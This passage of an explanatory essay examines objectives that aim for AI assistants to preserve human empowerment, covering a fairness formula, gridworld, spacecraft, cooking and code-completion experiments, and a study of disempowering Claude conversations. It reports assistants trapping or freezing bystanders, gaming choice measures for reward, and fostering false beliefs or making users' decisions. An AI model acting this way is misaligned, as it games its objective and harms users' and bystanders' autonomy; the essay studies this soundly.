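- An assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run.
- One that could also pull them built a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way.
- One that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there.
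- One that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

The trapped bystander counts as disempowered only because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. The bystander is no worse off than with no assistant.

Yang and colleagues also tried a joint objective, which adds the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weight, in 110 other layouts where people had to collect a key before entering their goal. The user-only assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. In those 106, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment 52% of the time and had no significant effect the other 48%. It is unclear from the paper whether the baseline for this comparison is the random assistant or the user-only one. The joint objective largely removed the problem if the baseline is the random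 assistant, but may have left about half of the bystanders no better off if it is the user-only one.

The bystander reached more goals under the joint objective, and the user reached fewer. An assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which becomes harder as their number grows. The simulated bystanders never adapted to the assistant, whereas the neighbour in the corridor could complain.

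### Combining everyone's power into one score

A plain sum also ignores how people share power. It gives 8 bits whether two people have 4 bits each or one has 7 and the other has 1. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* instead uses

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

where the sum runs over all people and *I* is each person's goal-attainment power. The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the AI favours equality. This is the sum that the AI tried to keep low in the example of the lake, converted into bits so that a higher score is better.

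With ξ = 1, a person with 4 bits contributes 1/16, so two such people contribute 1/8 and score 3. A person with 7 bits contributes 1/128 and a person with 1 bit contributes 1/2, so together they score about 0.98. Moving one bit from the first person to the second, which leaves them with 6 and 2, would raise their score to 1.91.

The formula follows from a list of axioms. The score doesn't depend on who has which amount of power. A gain to anyone raises it, and people whose power stays the same don't affect which of two states ranks higher. Adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, and delaying everyone's goals equally doesn't change the ranking. Ruling out the alternative formulas takes one more axiom, which can be either that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the score, or that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who was equally powerful.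 The logarithm comes from requiring that one person's independent choices add up.

The trade-offs between people with similar power are fairly mild. Under a rule of thumb in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, an AI that takes one option from someone who has 100 can make up for it by giving two to another person with 100, or five to someone with 200.

### Protecting a person's last choice

The trade-offs become much harsher near zero bits. Suppose eight people each have 1 bit, enough to choose between two things, and ξ is 3. Each contributes 2⁻³ = 1/8, so the total is 1. If the AI takes away one person's choice, that person alone contributes 1. The other seven still contribute something however much they gain, so the total rises above 1, which is worse. In general, gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start at 1 bit can't justify taking one person's last bit.

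At ξ = 1, this protects a person only against gains to one other person. With three people at 1 bit each, the total the AI minimizes is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. If one person drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the total falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the AI makes the trade.

Gains count for less when they go to people who start with more power, so more of those people must gain to justify taking someone else's last bit. If each of them would go from 5 bits to 6, then at ξ = 1 more than 32 would have to gain before the AI took one person's last bit, and at ξ = 3 more than 32,768 would. To protect that person against any gain to 8 billion others who start with 10 bits each, ξ would have to be about 3.3.

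### Weighing people across time and uncertainty

The AI then combines the scores for different moments in a similar way. It adds up 2^(−η*P*), where *P* is the score at each moment and η (eta) sets how strongly the AI favors power that stays steady over time. Later moments get less weight. At η = 1 and without discounting, two years with a score of 3 give 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25. A year at 5 followed by a year at 1 gives about 0.53, which is worse because lower totals are better.

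This discourages the AI from letting one generation prosper in ways that harm the next, but discounting weakens the protection. With a discount of 1% a year, a year a century from now gets only 37% of the weight of this year.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose two people take turns over two years, each having 4 bits in one year and none in the other. In a second case, one person has 4 bits in both years and the other has none. Each year's score is the same in both cases, so the AI's objective rates taking turns and permanent inequality equally. An appendix to *A Fair Objective* describes an alternative that first combines each person's power over their lifetime and then compares people. With ξ above 1, that version rates taking turns higher. The paper uses the other order for practical reasons, including that it gives a score for the present moment and resembles common practice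 in climate economics.

The last parameter, ρ (rho), sets how much uncertainty lowers the value of a score. At ρ = 1, a coin toss between scores of 5 and 1 is worth the same as a certain score of about 1.9, which is below the average of 3. At ρ = 2, the same toss is worth 1.5.

### Dangerous abilities

According to *A Fair Objective*, the AI would probably be even more reluctant to give people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves. The 2025 version calculates a limit on self-harm for the example of a pill that causes a permanent coma. If a person has 100 options and the AI discounts the future by 1% per step, the AI provides the pill only when the chance of her taking it is below about one in a million per step.

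A similar calculation works for harm to others. Suppose a car would double a woman's options, but she might kill someone with it who has 10 bits and 40 years left. If she already has 10 bits, the car improves the total by about 0.0005 a year, while the death would worsen it by almost 1 in each of the 40 years. At ξ = 1 and without discounting, the AI would withhold the car if the risk of that death were above about 1 in 82,000 a year.

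If she has 2 bits, the limit is about 1 in 320. A more generous limit makes some sense for someone who can't get to work without a car, but the people she might hit would have to accept a risk 256 times as high because she has few options.

### Sharing scarce resources

If the AI can divide money between two people, and each pound gives them the same number of extra bits, it will split the money equally. It will also do so if later pounds add fewer bits than earlier ones, or slightly more.

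The AI may give all of a resource to one person if half of it would do very little for each of two people. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a share *m* of a resource gives a person *m*² bits, so the whole amount gives one person 1 bit, while half gives each person only 0.25 bits. The AI minimizes a total across both people. At ξ = 1, this total is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 if one person gets everything and about 1.68 if they split the resource equally, so the AI gives everything to one person. If the stakes were higher, and the whole resource gave one person more than about 3.5 bits with the same squared relationship, an equal split would be better under this objective.

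A formula that favours equality doesn't always favour the disadvantaged. Suppose two people will die without a medicine, and there is enough for only one. The first would have 6 bits after treatment, and the second would have 3 because of a disability. Saving the first leaves a total of 1/64 + 1 ≈ 1.02, and saving the second leaves 1/8 + 1 ≈ 1.13. The AI prefers the lower total, so it favours the person without the disability. Both would have 0 bits if untreated, so the formula gives the second person no priority for having fewer options in life.

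### Majority rule

Suppose five residents vote on whether to turn a courtyard into a garden or a car park. The AI has no information about what anyone wants, so when it calculates one resident's power, it averages over everything the other four might want, which amounts to treating their votes as random.

A resident who wants the garden gets it if at least two of the other four vote for it, which has a probability of 11/16. The same is true of the car park. At ζ = 2, each resident therefore has log₂(2 × (11/16)²) ≈ −0.08 bits, slightly less than the 0 bits they would have if the AI simply announced a garden.

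| Who decides | Total over individuals (lower is better) | Total over every possible group (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, whatever the residents want | 5 | 31 |
| A majority of the residents | 5.3 | 19.8 |
| One resident | 8.5 | 38 |

So the AI prefers a vote to letting one resident decide, but it would rather not hold a vote, because its preference for reliability makes one certain outcome worth more than two uncertain ones. With 101 voters, the AI would favour a vote only if ζ were below about 1.12.

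*A Fair Objective* mentions in a footnote that designers could also count the power of groups. The last column of the table does this, treating each of the 31 groups of residents like a person with shared goals. The vote scores best on this measure because any three residents who agree can get what they want for certain. But the number of groups doubles with every new resident, and the AI would have to decide which groups have goals worth counting.

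### Who counts?

The formula assumes a fixed list of people, and its results depend heavily on who is included. If *n* people each have *I* bits of power, then at ξ = 1 the score is *I* − log₂ *n*. Doubling the population therefore lowers the score by 1 bit, even if everyone, including the newcomers, has *I* bits.

An AI that added people to the list at birth would have a reason to discourage births, because every new person would make the total worse. If the list instead included everyone who might ever exist, with 0 bits for those not yet born, creating a person with just 1 bit would improve the total by 0.5. That is as much as giving unlimited power to 512 people who already have 10 bits, so the AI would favor as many births as possible. If the list included only people alive today, births wouldn't affect the total, but what happens to later generations wouldn't affect it either.

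Averaging over people would remove the direct penalty for a larger population. But it would violate the axiom about all-powerful newcomers, because adding such a person would improve the average. An AI could also raise the average by leaving the least powerful people out of the calculation.

A sum creates the same incentive, and not only when people die. Removing a patient in a permanent coma, who has 0 bits, would improve the total more than any possible gain to the patient could. Adding animals would worsen the total. If a hen has 1 bit, it contributes as much as 512 people with 10 bits each, so an AI that counted hens might spend most of its effort on them. *A Fair Objective* leaves open who counts.

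### How much may the better-off lose?

There is a good case for strong equality. The paper's main concern is that AI could leave people powerless. A formula that gave the powerful more weight might let an AI justify this by pointing to the gains of a few. Under *P*, nobody can become so powerful that their gains outweigh everyone else's needs. For someone with 10 bits, even unlimited power would improve the total by less than 0.001. The AI also has no reason to take power from anyone unless someone else benefits, because every loss lowers the score.

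But the benefit can be tiny compared with the loss. At ξ = 1, raising one person from 1 bit to 1.1 improves the total by about 0.033, enough to justify halving the options of 34 people who each have 10 bits (1,024 options). It would also justify reducing one person from 20 bits (about a million options) to 5 bits (32 options). At ξ = 3, the setting that protects a person's last choice against seven others, the same small gain would justify halving the options of about 3.6 million people with 10 bits each.

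*A Fair Objective* concedes that its aversion to inequality might seem extreme. Someone who keeps 512 of 1,024 options may still live well, but that depends on which ones they lose. A goal-agnostic AI can't tell whether it is taking away a rarely used holiday home or the only work someone ever wanted to do.

The version in which human power only limits what an AI does for its user wouldn't solve this, because the limit applies to everyone's total power, so the user's gains could still make up for a bystander's losses. Designers could set a separate limit for each person, so that the AI may not reduce anyone's power, which would protect the neighbour in the corridor. But if the boxes had been blocking her door from the start, and the only other place for them slightly narrowed the man's way out, the robot couldn't move them to let her out.

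## What have experiments with these objectives shown?

Most experiments test only whether an assistant helps its user, which it could do while harming bystanders. Multi-person tests like those of Yang and colleagues are exceptions. Exact empowerment is slow to calculate, so researchers usually optimise an approximation, and the choice of approximation affects what each result shows.

### Moving blocks and landing spacecraft

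Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, first tested assistance on a grid where a simulated person was trapped by blocks too heavy for them to move. An assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. To estimate empowerment, the researchers simulated 1,000 random futures and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. They also tested their faster proxy (the variance of the end states) and assistants that tried to infer the person's goal. The table gives the results for a person in the centre with a block on each side, over 100 trials with random goals.

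| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximises the variance proxy | 100% | 6.7 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so nothing changed until time ran out. The empowerment assistant avoided this problem but took almost twice as many steps as a goal-inference assistant with a short, correct list of goals. Helping without inferring the person's goal therefore worked better when the AI's list of goals was wrong or very long.

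Du and colleagues recruited 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft between two flags, sharing the controls with an AI co-pilot that couldn't see the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two co-pilots. Both co-pilots earned a reward for landing in the right place, and one also earned a small bonus that grew with the variance of the craft's final position across ten random futures. The bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33% (p < 0.0001).

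This success rate is fairly close to goal-attainment power, because the landing sites were random and hidden from the co-pilot. If each site counts as a goal and all are equally hard to reach, the bonus added 2 × log₂(33/17) ≈ 1.9 bits at ζ = 2. But the landing reward also shaped the co-pilot. The bonus helped only at a low weight, and at a high weight it produced the hovering that Zhao cited.

The players' sense of control improved less clearly. They rated it 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference was not significant after correction for the seven questions asked (p = 0.175). The only difference that remained significant was in ratings of the statement that the co-pilot made parts of the task easier. Players' comments suggested that they had gained stability and lost some control over the side thrusters.

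### Helping without any task reward

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, removed the task reward. Their helper earned points only for increasing the choices of a "leader", which was another program with a goal of its own. They tried three measures of choice:

- the number of states the leader could reach within a set number of steps
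- the entropy of the leader's state after those steps
- the entropy of the leader's next action

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested helpers in three environments and judged them by the leader's reward. In one test, the leader could reach an apple only while the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helpers did much better than those trained with other methods that ignored the leader's reward, and in some cases better than those trained on that reward directly. They also found cases where maximising choice led to worse behaviour.

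The third measure takes the least computation and is the easiest to game. It is high whenever the leader's next move is hard to predict, so a helper could score well by bringing the leader to a place where it acts indecisively. Every leader was a program, so the experiments also can't show how people would respond.

### Learning how much a person's actions matter

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) wanted a measure that would work in more complicated settings, so they used "effective empowerment", the mutual information between what a person actually does now and what happens later. Unlike channel capacity, it doesn't require searching for the most informative pattern of actions.

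The researchers estimated how much information a person's action carries about the future by contrastive learning, in which a neural network learns to distinguish the future that followed a situation from futures taken from other runs. One part of the system uses the person's action and another part doesn't. If including the action raises the estimated probability of the real future from 10% to 40%, the action carried log₂(40/10) = 2 bits of information about that future. The assistant receives this number of bits as its reward.

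On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than the older proxy but eventually did as well. With more blocks, the older proxy did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while the new method still helped. The researchers also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a program trained by imitation playing the person's part. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points with the new assistant, 69 with a random one, 39 with one that inferred the person's reward and 5 with the older proxy. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.7, in the same order.

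In the ring-shaped kitchen, one pot was nearly full, but the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another onion to that pot. This made the partner's action matter more, which the assistant's reward measured, even though filling the first pot might have produced a meal sooner.

Effective empowerment also depends on what people do, so someone who always leaves the lamp on scores 0 again. Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees people a certain average reward. But the proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, and we can infer little from an average about someone with one particular goal. The researchers warn that an assistant shouldn't discourage a family from having a child because children limit where they can go on holiday. They also point out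 that flipping one sign would turn the method into a way to disempower someone, such as a political opponent.

### Teaching a language model where to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often start a long block of code well but then make a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the obvious part and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

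Their method, Empower, turns finished programs into training examples:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Give the first part to a language model, without telling it what problem the program is meant to solve.
3. Calculate how likely the model thinks the actual continuation is, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one.
4. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
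5. Train the assistant to write exactly that continuation and stop.

Nobody has to rate the suggestions, because the training assumes that a programmer would accept what they were about to write anyway. The threshold is 2^(−η), and the designer chooses η (eta). Here is an invented example of how the total probability falls as a suggestion gets longer.

| Token | Probability given the text before it | Probability of the whole suggestion |
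|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 98% | 97% |
| 3 | 95% | 92% |
| 4 | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 90% | 50% |
| 6 | 30% | 15% |
| 7 | 30% | 4% |

In the main simulations, η was 0.32, which puts the threshold at about 80%, so the training example would end after the third token. In the study with real people, η was 4 and the threshold was about 6%, so the example would end after the sixth token. The assistant in that study learned to continue past several uncertain choices.

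The link to empowerment is that the mutual information between a programmer's next token and the later program can't exceed the entropy of that token. An easily predicted token has low entropy, so typing it gives the programmer little influence over the later program, and they may as well leave it to the assistant. Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy from a single example, as the negative logarithm of the probability of the text that came next, and they call this a rough approximation.

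The inequality implies that a predictable token has low effective empowerment, but not that an unpredictable one has high effective empowerment. A programmer might call a variable "total", "result" or "answer", and the model can't predict which, even though the program runs the same way with any of them. The assistant may therefore stop at a trivial choice.

It may also keep writing past an important choice, because bits measure how surprising a choice is, not how much depends on it. Suppose 95% of programs use "less than" at a certain point and this one needs "less than or equal to". The token carries little information on average, but a wrong guess breaks the program.

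The assistant also learns by imitating selected pieces of text and never receives a score for what the programmer can do later. Only the argument about entropy connects those pieces to empowerment.

### Results with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on solutions to 4,138 competitive programming questions. The method is meant to learn from text people have written, but a language model wrote these solutions, and the researchers didn't remove the incorrect ones. It is not yet known whether the method works as well on human code.

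A larger language model then played the programmer on 554 new problems. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and added up to ten tokens of its own. A problem counted as solved if the program passed every test. The researchers compared Empower with untrained assistants, some limited to short suggestions, and with assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

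| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Solved with Empower | Solved with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings. The standard errors are about 1 to 2 percentage points, so its lead in the fifth row could be chance, but the other leads are harder to attribute to chance. Choosing where to stop seems to help more than just keeping suggestions short.

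The preprint's abstract also claims an average increase of 192% over an assistant trained on fixed-length continuations. Its detailed results show an increase that large in only one pairing, the Llama assistant with the Llama programmer. Averaged across the three assistants, the increase over training on 20-token continuations is about 117% with one programmer and 98% with the other. The version for the machine learning conference ICML, also titled *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, omits the 192% figure from its abstract.

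More seriously, the detailed results don't include a programmer working alone. The simulated programmers were much larger models than their assistants, so a poor assistant could easily have held them back. The comparison shows that Empower was better than other assistants, but not that programmers could do more with it than on their own.

### The study with 18 people

Ellis and colleagues also tested the method on 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a walk across a grid with lava or an unusual keyboard. They worked for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was a Llama model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

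Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more in practice. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 52% to 94%. Eleven people (61%) found its suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

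| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Accepted suggestions per person (calculated) | 17 | 21 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The Empower assistant's acceptance rate was 1.9 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 31%. People turned down more than nine in ten suggestions from each assistant, and they accepted fewer in total from the Empower assistant because it made far fewer. The reported p-value for acceptance is 0.0002, which is about what you get by treating every suggestion as independent. But the same person's decisions tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

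The deletion figures also depend on suggestion length. People deleted 26% fewer characters per suggestion they accepted from the Empower assistant, but its suggestions were only about half as long as the other assistant's. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from the Empower assistant and 16% from the other. Even so, 17 of the 18 participants said the Empower assistant's work needed less deleting.

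These results suggest that people liked an assistant that interrupted them less. They don't show whether the empowerment argument explains this preference, because no other assistant in the study made suggestions as short and infrequent. The simulations did include assistants with short suggestions, but used a much stricter threshold than the study with people.

### Do preference and acceptance measure freedom?

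An assistant could get a very high acceptance rate by finishing half-typed words. This would save the programmer some keystrokes but barely change which programs they could write. An assistant could also raise its acceptance rate by making its suggestions look convincing, even when they are wrong.

In Ellis and colleagues' simulations, programmers did not always solve more problems with the assistant whose suggestions they accepted more often. The Llama programmer accepted 54% of the suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant limited to ten tokens, and 32% of those from Empower. But it solved only 15.6% of the problems with the untrained assistant, and 28.2% with Empower. The researchers therefore also used a score that counts only correct programs and subtracts for the text the programmer had to read and write. This score measures useful help better, though every programmer still had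 the same goal of passing the tests.

People's preference for one assistant over another is also weak evidence that it leaves them more choice. They may enjoy an assistant because it leaves the interesting decisions to them, or because it makes those decisions and spares them the effort.

A test of whether an assistant increases people's freedom would give participants different goals without telling the assistant which goal each person had. Half could try to write the fastest program and half the most readable one. If both groups succeeded more often than people working alone, the assistant would have expanded what they could achieve. The spacecraft study came closer to such a test because its landing sites varied. Ellis and colleagues recorded 25 minutes of unassisted work but did not report whether people made more progress with an assistant than without one.

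### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* gives more direct evidence that people can like an AI that weakens their control, though it doesn't test an empowerment objective. It looks for harm in 1.5 million conversations between the public and Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The study looks for three kinds of risk. In *reality distortion*, the AI could lead someone to false beliefs, for example by agreeing that strangers are following them. In *value judgement distortion*, the person hands moral judgements to the AI, such as whether a partner is "toxic". In *action distortion*, the AI makes or carries out personal decisions, often by writing messages that the person sends unchanged.

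One AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each risk. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" that should have been "severe" still passes. Anthropic published these approximate rates in its own summary:

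| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These are rates of *potential* harm, because a conversation rarely reveals what someone values or does next. The researchers found signs that people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs that people had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. In the second group, some people had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, since people who regret something may never return to tell the AI.

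The researchers also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted judgements that weren't their own. But it was still above average when people had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

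People who leave ratings may not be typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat approval as evidence of empowerment. A developer who trained an assistant on these ratings could reward it for making people's judgements for them.

The researchers also tested a preference model, a system developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose the best. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it. So ordinary training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither made the problem much worse on these prompts nor reliably discouraged disempowering answers.

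The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% for software development. Ellis and colleagues tested their assistant on software development, where this kind of harm is rarest.

The stopping rule might help with action distortion, since an assistant that stopped at the first real decision couldn't write a whole break-up message. It is less clear that the rule would help with false beliefs, because in a long conversation about being followed, the most predictable next sentence may be another claim about the followers.

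### Do these assistants change what people want?

None of these experiments with choice-preserving objectives measured whether the assistant changed what its user wanted. In most of them, the assistant couldn't have done so, because the user was a program with a fixed goal or fixed behavior. When the users were people, the researchers gave them their goals, telling them to land between the flags or pass the tests.

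The experiments also didn't optimise goal-attainment power. Heitzig and Potham describe how to calculate it, by working backwards through a world model or by an approximate form of reinforcement learning, and they examine what an AI would do in simple situations. Results for the variance of a spacecraft's position or the predictability of code are weak evidence of how their objective would perform with real people.

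A direct test could follow the design of the persuasion experiments, which measured opinions before and after a conversation and included a control group. Researchers would ask people what they wanted to achieve, randomly assign them an empowerment-trained assistant, an ordinary one or none, and ask again after several months. A change in people's aims wouldn't prove manipulation, because good advice can change them too. Researchers would also have to examine how each change happened and whether the person still welcomed it after learning what the assistant had done.

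Even if Empower's probabilities are accurate, suggestions with a probability of 80% will differ from what the programmer would have written one time in five. Programmers who accept those suggestions anyway replace their own choice with a more common one. Over thousands of suggestions, their programs could become more alike, and so could their ideas of what a program should look like, even though they could have rejected any of the suggestions. Researchers could look for this effect in programmers who use Empower.
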